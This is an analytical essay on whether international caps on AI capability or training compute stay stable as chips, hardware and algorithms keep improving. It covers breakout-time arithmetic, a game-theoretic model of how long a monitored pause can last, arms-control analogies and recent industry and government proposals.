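# Growing overhang and the stability of long-lived AI capability caps

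## What a capability cap limits and what it leaves growing

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be. For instance, governments or the companies that build the most advanced systems might agree that nobody will build AI more capable than the best human experts. Such a limit appeals to people who think AI beyond that level could escape human control but who still want to use AI below it.

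A limit on AI systems does not limit the means of making them. Factories keep producing chips, engineers design faster ones, and researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. A party that broke the agreement in its tenth year would therefore start from a much better position than one that broke it in its first. The overhang is the gap between the capability an agreement permits and the capability someone could quickly reach with existing chips and algorithms. The question is whether a growing overhang weakens a long-lived cap unless its parties keep tightening it.

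The word "overhang" also appears in an older argument that pausing AI backfires because progress speeds up sharply once the parties lift the pause. The worry here is that somebody will cheat while a limit is still in force.

### Compute caps and capability caps

Capability is hard to limit by treaty because inspectors have no instrument that measures it, and a developer may not know what a system can do until long after training it. Most written proposals therefore use a compute cap, a limit on the computation that goes into training or running a system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. Some proposals also limit FLOP per second, which is the speed of the machine.

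In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that compute is an indirect proxy for risk but defend using it. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas compute can be measured objectively and regulators can act on it before the system exists.

Progress undermines the two kinds of cap differently. Suppose a compute cap forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability that a given amount of compute yields, triples every year. After one year, the largest permitted run produces a system that would have taken 3×10^25 FLOP at the start, and after three years, one that would have taken 2.7×10^26. If a dangerous system would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the original methods, a developer can build it within the rules after a little more than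 four years. The capability allowed under the treaty rises even though its compute limit stays the same.

A capability cap keeps the permitted level fixed while the gap between that level and what a determined party could build grows. Over the same four years, the compute needed to build the dangerous system has fallen by a factor of a hundred. The system is still forbidden and compliant developers are no closer to it, but anyone willing to break the rule can now do so with far less compute.

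The obvious fix for one of these two problems leads to the other. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect innovation to make any fixed compute threshold outdated soon, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel would watch a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. If the panel did this perfectly, it would turn the compute cap into a capability cap and stop the creep. But each time the panel lowered the threshold, it would forbid smaller training runs, which could be done on smaller and less conspicuous clusters of chips.

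In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a more direct way to measure capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Lower is better, and developers usually quote its logarithm, the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, which The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives as a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to resolve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better than they can now.

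A limit of this kind prevents the gradual capability gains that better algorithms allow under a compute cap. If a better algorithm reaches a lower loss on the same chips, the lower loss counts against the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

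A perplexity cap would still let capability creep up as developers learn to add more after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December that a limit on pretraining would push companies to scale up the later stage that trains models by rewarding good outputs. In figures from Kaplan that The Rupture Brief relays, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

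Loss is also hard to compare across companies because each one measures it on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed threshold than they are. A shared test text and a common unit seem enough to fix this. Kaplan's objection is harder to fix because it concerns what loss doesn't measure.

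### The three things that grow

Three quantities can increase beneath a cap, and a defector's position depends on their product.

A cap on what developers may train does not by itself stop the world's stock of chips from growing, since permitted systems need chips too, and serving a billion users takes a great many. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The larger the stock, the smaller the fraction a cheat has to divert to obtain a given number of chips. Ten thousand chips is already only about one in two thousand of the chips in that count.

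The performance of each chip can also keep growing under a capability cap. Analysts often measure mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A newer chip may count as several. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts of electricity. As engineers improve the hardware, the same computing power needs fewer chips and a smaller building.

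Algorithmic efficiency differs from the other two because a better training method is knowledge, which doesn't have to be manufactured, shipped and installed as chips do. It can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, and it gets more out of every chip already installed, including any that inspectors don't know about.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system, so the parties must keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same systems. Better hardware instead makes a given threshold harder to enforce, because the same compute fits into smaller facilities. Methods for training across slow connections also make enforcement harder, because they let a developer spread one run over several sites or over consumer hardware.

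A cap at the level of top human experts would permit systems that are good at AI research. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that researchers already find that their models help them develop better models faster. Unless the agreement also restricts what permitted systems may work on, the cap could leave in place a large workforce of AI systems capable of widening the overhang.

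### Breakout time and the payoff from defecting

Defection means breaking the agreement by advancing beyond the cap, openly or in secret. Breakout time is the time from the decision to defect until the defector has a decisive or dangerous capability. Within that time, the other parties must notice that something is wrong, confirm that it is a breach, agree on a response and carry it out. The time they have to do this is the response window, which can be as long as the breakout time if the defection is open but is shortened by however long the defection stays secret.

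Whether defection is worth it depends on more than the chance of getting away with it. Let p be the probability that the defector succeeds before the others stop it, V the value of success, and L the loss it suffers if they catch it in time, with both measured against simply keeping the agreement. Defection then pays, on average, when

pV > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (V + L).

A defector needs a better than even chance of success if the prize equals the penalty, but only one chance in ten if the prize is nine times the penalty.

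Growth beneath the cap changes both sides of this comparison. It raises p because a shorter breakout time gives the other parties less opportunity to interrupt. It also raises V because the defector does not have to stop just above the cap. Each year, the same hidden cluster running for the same number of months would get further past the cap, while compliant parties stay where they were. To offset this, the parties would have to increase the penalty or detect violations faster.

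How large V seems to a government depends on what its officials believe, and some believe it is enormous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). For someone who thinks this way, even a very small chance of success justifies cheating, and the mere suspicion that the other side is cheating is alarming. Companies face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that increasingly agree on the need to slow down, but none of them can risk slowing down alone.

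Two things limit V, however. A party has nothing to gain from defecting if it expects to lose control of a system beyond the cap, as many supporters of a cap do. The overhang also helps the other parties, because the progress that shortens one party's breakout time shortens everyone's. If they could match a defector within weeks of discovering the defection, its lead might be worth little, though the cap would be gone by then.

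### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. They are not a forecast.

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP today, and that a defector has 10,000 H100s, which together deliver 4×10^18 FLOP per second, or about two-fifths of their rated peak. The training run would take 2.5×10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the defector's hardware stays the same, both the compute required and the length of the run fall by a factor of three each year.

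| Years of progress under the cap | Compute needed | Run on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 79,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^26 FLOP | 2.6 years | 26,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^25 FLOP | 107 days | 2,900 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 330 |

If a defector started the run in the first year of this agreement, inspectors could overlook the cluster for several years and still find it in time. By the fifth year, they would have less than two weeks to find it and persuade their governments to act. The last column shows the same change for a defector willing to spend a year on the run, who needs a steadily smaller cluster.

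Progress also increases what a one-year run on the 10,000 chips can achieve. Today the run supplies about an eighth of the compute the dangerous system needs. After three years of progress it supplies about three and a half times what is needed, and after five years about thirty times.

The figure of 7.9 years also somewhat overstates how long the cap would delay a defector. A defector who foresaw the tripling would finish soonest by waiting about two years, until the run takes eleven months, and would be done roughly 2.9 years from today. Such a defector has a reason to comply for a while, keep the chips and start later, so a quiet early period is weak evidence that the agreement is working.

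The example leaves out a good deal, most of which would slow the defector down. The training run is only the last step. Before it, the defector has to run experiments, many of which fail and all of which use compute. The defector also needs data and skilled people, and others may notice that those people are missing from their usual jobs. Once the run takes only 12 days, these other steps make up nearly all of the breakout time, and further gains in efficiency barely shorten it.

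The tripling may not continue, either. Published estimates of the actual rate differ, and they describe a period when developers could train ever larger models. Under a cap, researchers would lose the large experiments that show which ideas work at scale. A method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a huge run can also save much less in a small one, and a sufficiently capable model may have a minimum size that no known method can reduce. Any of these effects would make the run times in the table shrink more slowly.

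However, the example assumes that the hardware doesn't change. If the defector doubled its hidden stock and replaced every chip with one twice as fast, the 107-day run in the third year would take 27 days.

### Where caps stand

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Four of them specify the largest training run they would allow. A draft agreement from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10^25, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, which is a little over six years of progress at the tripling rate in the example.

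Three of the four proposals add a lower tier in which runs are legal but supervised. The MIRI draft requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and the two looser proposals require a licence from 10^25 FLOP. The looser proposals also limit cluster speed, one to 10^19 FLOP per second and the other to 10^20. The 10,000 chips in the example would stay below both speed limits, but their owner would need a licence.

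None of these limits is in force. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, but a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties and may keep training.

The AI industry came closest to asking for a limit in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) also lists leaders at Google as supporters. Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a "speed limit" on AI systems that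 develop improved versions of themselves.

Unlike a cap, a speed limit lets the permitted level of capability rise, only more slowly, so the gap between what is allowed and what is achievable need not widen as it does under a fixed ceiling. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. In the terms used above, he was proposing a limit with a small V. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, notes that Amodei conceded the United States and China might not manage a limit they could verify.

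President Trump rejected the slowdown within days, on the grounds that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer pointed out at the time that the companies themselves had not settled whether a slower pace would mean a capability threshold, a compute allocation, or a division of resources between running current models and developing new ones.

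The two governments have since taken two small steps, neither of which limits capability or compute. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, after a meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

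Proposals from inside and around the industry have become more specific. Besides Pachocki's perplexity limits, a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety improves. This is a full capability cap, but ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI left the exact threshold open.

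In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Such a rule sets no ceiling on what AI may do, but it restricts the research that improves algorithms, which a capability cap alone does not. The company would still have the chips, however, and could use them for research again if it abandoned the rule.

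## The view that any fixed cap loses its hold with time

Some people think the growing overhang means that no fixed cap can hold indefinitely, even if both sides want it to last and neither has cheated yet. The economist Li Gan (2026) makes the most detailed case for this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two rival countries that stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In the main example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. After that, the inspections needed to keep both countries honest cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

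For comparison, in the Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts for five years.

### The four payoffs

The two countries are a leader and a follower. At each review date, each country either continues to pause or secretly starts advancing, and what it gains depends on what the other does.

| Outcome | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 2.5 |
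| It advances and the other does not answer (breakout) | 3.2 |
| Both advance (race) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to a country and that control over what comes afterwards is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one of them breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

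Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other keeps to the cap, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by keeping to the cap.

### What deterrence costs

Inspectors change this by finding some secret programmes in time. In the model they make m findings a month on average, at random moments, so within a response window of w months they catch a defector with probability 1 − e^(−mw). When they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 and sitting still only 0.6. A defector that escapes gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

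e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

The chance of escape must therefore be no higher than 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. This limit comes from the earlier condition for defection, p > L/(V + L), with a gain V of 0.7 and a loss L of 1.5. Taking logarithms gives the monitoring needed, m ≥ 0.383/w, so halving the window w doubles the number of findings needed per month.

Monitoring that yields m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. This maximum equals the minimum needed to deter cheating when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the countries will accept.

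Deterrence takes little inspection at first. With a 12-month window, catching 32 per cent of defectors is enough, because the loss from being caught is more than twice the gain from success. But a country that cheats anyway will probably succeed. Even if both countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, inspectors would catch a breakout within 12 months only about half the time, which won't reassure anyone who thinks a single successful breakout would be a disaster.

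### Why the window shrinks

In the main example, the window is the time a follower advancing in secret would need to reach the leader's frozen level. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. Part of its progress comes from its own research and part from picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows and leaves the last stretch to the follower's own, slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed a, and diffusion closed a share δ of an initial gap G each month, catching up would take

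T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

In the full calibration, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

However, the follower's own research speeds up. In the model, compute doubles every six months and doing research twice as fast takes four times the compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that complies for a year and then cheats faces the same gap as before, but its research is twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year of the pause and to 5.74 after two.

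| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24 if they were funded to do so, but cooperation would then be worth 0.699 to each country, compared with 1.0 for racing. The leader's visible lead does not change throughout, so an observer who judged the agreement by that lead would see nothing wrong with it.

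An inspection standard that was adequate at the start can also become inadequate, even if the inspectors meet it. Suppose they commit to detecting any breakout within ten months. At first a breakout takes twelve months, which leaves two months to spare. By the end of the first year it takes less than ten, so detection at ten months comes too late.

### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time and finds that the last month in which cooperation can hold moves a good deal.

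| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |

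Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the cost, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when the game stops applying because the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Each month that a government needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months, because the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month.

Safety research makes cooperation more attractive but doesn't slow the secret programme. If the follower has to match the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and the countries will also pay more for inspectors, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work raises the cost of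 monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

The agreement is more fragile when the leader expects to win most of a race, because the follower then gains less from cooperating and so has less to lose by cheating.

### When the rivals are equal

In the main example, the follower depends heavily on the leader's ideas. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement between them can start.

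If the countries are equal in capability too, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. Catch-up time is then uninformative, and we have to ask how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures a decisive lead by Δ, the number of months a country racing openly at the start of the pause would have needed to gain it.

The window follows from the growth of research capacity, which is proportional to 2^(t/12) after t months. The research done in the first Δ months of open racing is then proportional to 2^(Δ/12) − 1. A secret programme that starts in month d and runs for τ months does 2^(d/12) × (2^(τ/12) − 1) on the same scale. Setting the two equal and solving for τ gives

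τ = 12 log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)].

If a 12-month lead is decisive, the term in round brackets equals 1, so the window is 12 log₂(1.5) = 7.02 months after one year of the pause and 12 log₂(1.25) = 3.86 months after two. It falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 12.4, half a year sooner than in the main example. If a six-month lead is decisive, the window is too short from the first day. If an 18-month lead is decisive, cooperation remains possible until month 22.8.

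The United States and China probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to the lag in the main example. But the length of the lag matters less than one might expect, because a follower that relies on the leader's ideas struggles with the last stretch, while one with plenty of its own compute doesn't.

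### A growing prize

All the results so far come from the shrinking window. The payoff from a successful breakout stays at 3.2 throughout the pause, although a growing overhang should also raise it.

Under the model's equations, the same months of secret work achieve more the later in the pause they begin. In one example, AI is frozen at the level where it can automate machine learning engineering, and a secret programme starts from that level with all the leader's research resources. Six months of work would cover about 10 per cent of the distance to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if the programme started on the first day of the pause, and about 73 per cent if it started two years later. It's hard to believe that a government would value these two breakouts equally.

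The following calculation of the effect on the agreement is not Gan's. If the breakout payoff rises from 3.2 to 3.5 and the other three payoffs stay the same, the temptation term becomes ln(2.5/1.5) = 0.511, and the critical window rises to 0.511/0.0556, or about 9.2 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level around month 10, so the agreement lasts little more than half as long, even though the speed of the secret programme has not changed. Between equals, with a 12-month decisive lead, the agreement ends at about month 6 instead of month 12.4. A breakout payoff above roughly 3.9 would rule out an agreement from the start.

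In practice, the payoff would rise gradually instead of jumping to 3.5 on the first day. If it began at 3.2 and rose by 0.02 a month, cooperation would end shortly before month 12, with the payoff at only about 3.4. The countries need a longer window just as the available one gets shorter.

The strength of this second effect depends on what grows, and it is greater when growth helps the cheat in particular. If control of the future instead becomes more valuable to everybody, the payoffs from cooperation and racing also rise, since each country expects half the control in both. A prize large enough to lift the breakout payoff to 3.5 would then raise the critical window only to about 7.4 months, and cooperation would last until about month 17.

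Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a related danger. It compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry wood to study the fire. Plan A pauses software progress while building up a great deal of compute, which would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, much faster if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, lists this criticism in *Additional research for Plan A* and suggests exploring a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms.

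In the payoff table, though, a more dangerous breakdown can also help stabilize the agreement. If the race were worth 0.8 instead of 1.0 and nothing else changed, the critical window would fall to about 5.5 months and the agreement would last longer, because both countries would have more to lose. This works only while racing is still better than waiting. Once the race is worth less than 0.6, neither country would restart in response to a breakout, so the threat of a race would no longer deter one. A large overhang might therefore hold an agreement together for a while, as nuclear arsenals are supposed to, but it would make a failure much worse.

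### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence supports the values the game assigns to survival and control, and the result is very sensitive to what governments believe. If they put the risk of catastrophe from a one-sided breakout at 30 per cent instead of 20, the breakout payoff drops to 2.7, the critical window shrinks to about 2.3 months, and the agreement lasts for the whole period the game covers. At 34 per cent, a breakout is worth no more than cooperation, so governments have no incentive to attempt one.

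A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't always make the agreement last longer, either. The risks in the game are much lower than those in the scenario the model draws on, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, a country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so at first no amount of monitoring deters one. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat of a response to deter a breakout, but by month 10.4 the window has shrunk so much that the agreement fails again. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement holds for about three days at the baseline monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost.

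The model also assumes that a leader who is overtaken has lost. Under the calibration it shouldn't, at least if the winner is whoever first reaches AI that surpasses top scientists. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader gets there first, at month 39.6. Three years of chip growth have by then cut the time the leader needs from 18 months to 3.6. Once the follower is ahead, it can no longer borrow the leader's ideas, and its own research proceeds at about an eighth of the leader's pace. It wins only if it can use its temporary lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling the leader's programme. That could happen, but it is an assumption about weapons and politics that isn't in the equations.

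Without the assumption, the follower is no longer a threat, but the leader still is. A secret programme in the leading country could cover the whole distance in 18 months if it started when the pause began, and in 6.52 months if it started two years later. The time needed would fall below the critical 6.89 months at month 22.8 of the pause. The agreement would still expire, but a few months later and because of the leader instead of the follower.

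The assumption about what a country can hide seems more doubtful. In the equal case, the defector secretly runs a full-speed national research effort using about half its chips. An inspected country could hardly do that for long. Suppose it hides 1.5 per cent of its chips, uses them all for research, and still needs the equivalent of a 12-month lead. By the same equations, its window starts at about 33 months and doesn't fall below 6.89 months until around month 43, provided that the hidden stock grows as fast as the open one. If inspectors can stop the hidden stock growing, and its methods don't improve, the window stays at a little over eight years. Whether inspectors can find small programmes is a separate question, but a cap between equals expires quickly only if the defector can hide a very large programme.

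The follower in the main example is easier to imagine as a covert project. It does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. It catches up within a year because it has just six months of progress to make up and gets most of the ideas from the leader.

The corrections so far mostly lengthen the agreement, but better algorithms would shorten it. In Gan's model, only cheaters find better training methods during the pause, so only compute makes research faster. Under a real cap, compliant researchers might keep publishing work that would also help a defector. According to the MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen about threefold each year. If we count better algorithms as extra compute, a yearly tripling on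 top of the assumed chip growth makes effective compute double about every 3.3 months. That is close to the rate in the case where cooperation ends at month 10.9.

Progress could also jump with little warning. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of ordinary progress. In the main example, a jump of that size would move the secret programme forward by the equivalent of 17 months of chip growth. If it came in the second month of the pause, the agreement would end almost immediately.

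A higher cap also leaves less time to catch a cheat. *AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, points out that the last stretch before dangerous AI will probably be the fastest, because better systems help build their successors. The numerical example freezes AI when it can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A pauses at a higher level, when AI matches the top human experts. In the model, AI at the upper milestone makes research ten times as fast with the same chips. Somebody who breaks a Plan A cap would start with those tools, and nobody knows how much further they would have to go to gain a decisive advantage.

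Gan's proof that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero assumes that the follower's research capacity keeps growing and everything else stays fixed. If the growth stops, the catch-up time stops shrinking, and an agreement that is still worth its monitoring costs at that point remains so indefinitely. Freezing the stock of chips would not be enough to stop the growth. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still double every seven and a half months instead of every six, so the catch-up time would shrink at about four-fifths of the original rate.

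I would put much less weight on month 18.9 than on the trend, and even the trend depends on monitoring not getting cheaper and cooperation not becoming more valuable. In the game, each review date is separate, and there are no false alarms and no renegotiation. Countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time may cooperate for longer than the game predicts. They may also quit earlier, since a government that expects the agreement to fail in month 19 has a reason to prepare in month 15.

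### Shifting power

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in explaining wars. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why two states would fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some peaceful division would always leave both better off. They may fight if power is shifting between them. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it's stronger it will want to renegotiate. The declining state knows this, so it attacks while it can.

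Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to share after each side has received as much as it could secure by force. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, the state's rival attacks first when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to trigger an attack.

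A growing overhang fits Powell's model only partly. In that model, states come into conflict because one is rising relative to the other, whereas under a cap the visible gap stays the same while both countries become more able to cheat. The overhang also grows gradually, while Powell's condition requires a large shift within a single period. This second difference matters less given Krainin (2015), which shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. An agreement that works for a year and a half and then collapses would follow much the same delayed pattern.

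Powell describes another route to war that is closer to the AI case. A state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Countries under a cap abandon it for nearly the same reason, when deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states can negotiate about the sources of power as well as the spoils. A rising state can make its promises about the future believable by scrapping weapons or pulling back troops now. In the paper's basic model, no shift in power, however large, leads to war if the states can bargain this way. This suggests that the parties to an AI cap should limit chips and research as well as capability.

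Chadefaux gives several reasons why such bargains fail that also apply to AI. Some sources of power are also sources of wealth, and a country may refuse to give up growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI chips are an example, since the same chips serve customers and train models. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided, so no concession is the right size. Knowledge is also hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this difficulty is less serious than it looks because knowledge usually needs material resources to have any effect, which is a decent argument for controlling chips even if nobody can control ideas.

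Secrecy also matters. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that a fully observable military build-up doesn't cause war, because the threat of attack deters the build-up in advance. Inspectors can count chips in declared data centres, so much of the build-up under a cap would be observable. But a country can switch civilian chips to forbidden research without buying any more, and counting chips won't reveal that.

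### Why not let a deal run for fifty years?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, also thinks a deal has a limited life, but one of decades. His *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives four reasons for not going too slowly. First, deals fall apart. The START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years. Second, a country might have hidden 1.5 per cent of its compute, which Plan A estimates could give it a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today may eventually need only a university laboratory's hardware. Fourth, the longer the world waits for AI's help, the longer it stays exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

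Only the two middle reasons concern the overhang. Better inspections or tighter limits would not address the last reason, and might not save a treaty from a dispute about something else, as when New START ran into trouble over Ukraine. By Alexander's argument, even a perfectly maintained cap will eventually fail, so the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

Alexander's ten years and Gan's 18.9 months differ mostly because the cheat has to achieve something different in each case. The follower in Gan's main example only has to pass a rival that has stopped six months ahead, while the hidden project in Plan A has to get through an intelligence explosion on a tiny share of the world's chips. The shorter figure matters more to someone who expects a brief lead to be decisive.

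Alexander's point about laboratory hardware is the most troubling for a permanent cap. Once a few scattered machines are enough to exceed the cap, countries that don't trust each other can't make a deal, because any of them could be hiding such machines. Alexander thinks the parties could slow progress toward that point with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might take intrusive state control or a general economic slowdown.

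If a cap can't last, its parties can at least decide beforehand how it should end. Finke reviews treaties on nuclear, biological and naval arms and on the environment, and finds that none gives specific criteria for dissolving the whole treaty; they mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end is easy to verify and has many precedents, but companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last years preparing to race.

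Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, and is meant to let the signatories stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Finke notes that construction could become faster if data centres at the smallest restricted scale become easier to build. The notice period would then have to be shortened, leaving the remaining parties less time to persuade a departing member to stay.

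## The view that a cap lasts if it is tightened and research is restricted

The agreement in Gan's model would not have to expire if the parties could stop research capacity from growing or lower their limits as fast as it grew. People who hold this view think caps weaken because their designers left out chips and research, and that including both would fix the problem.

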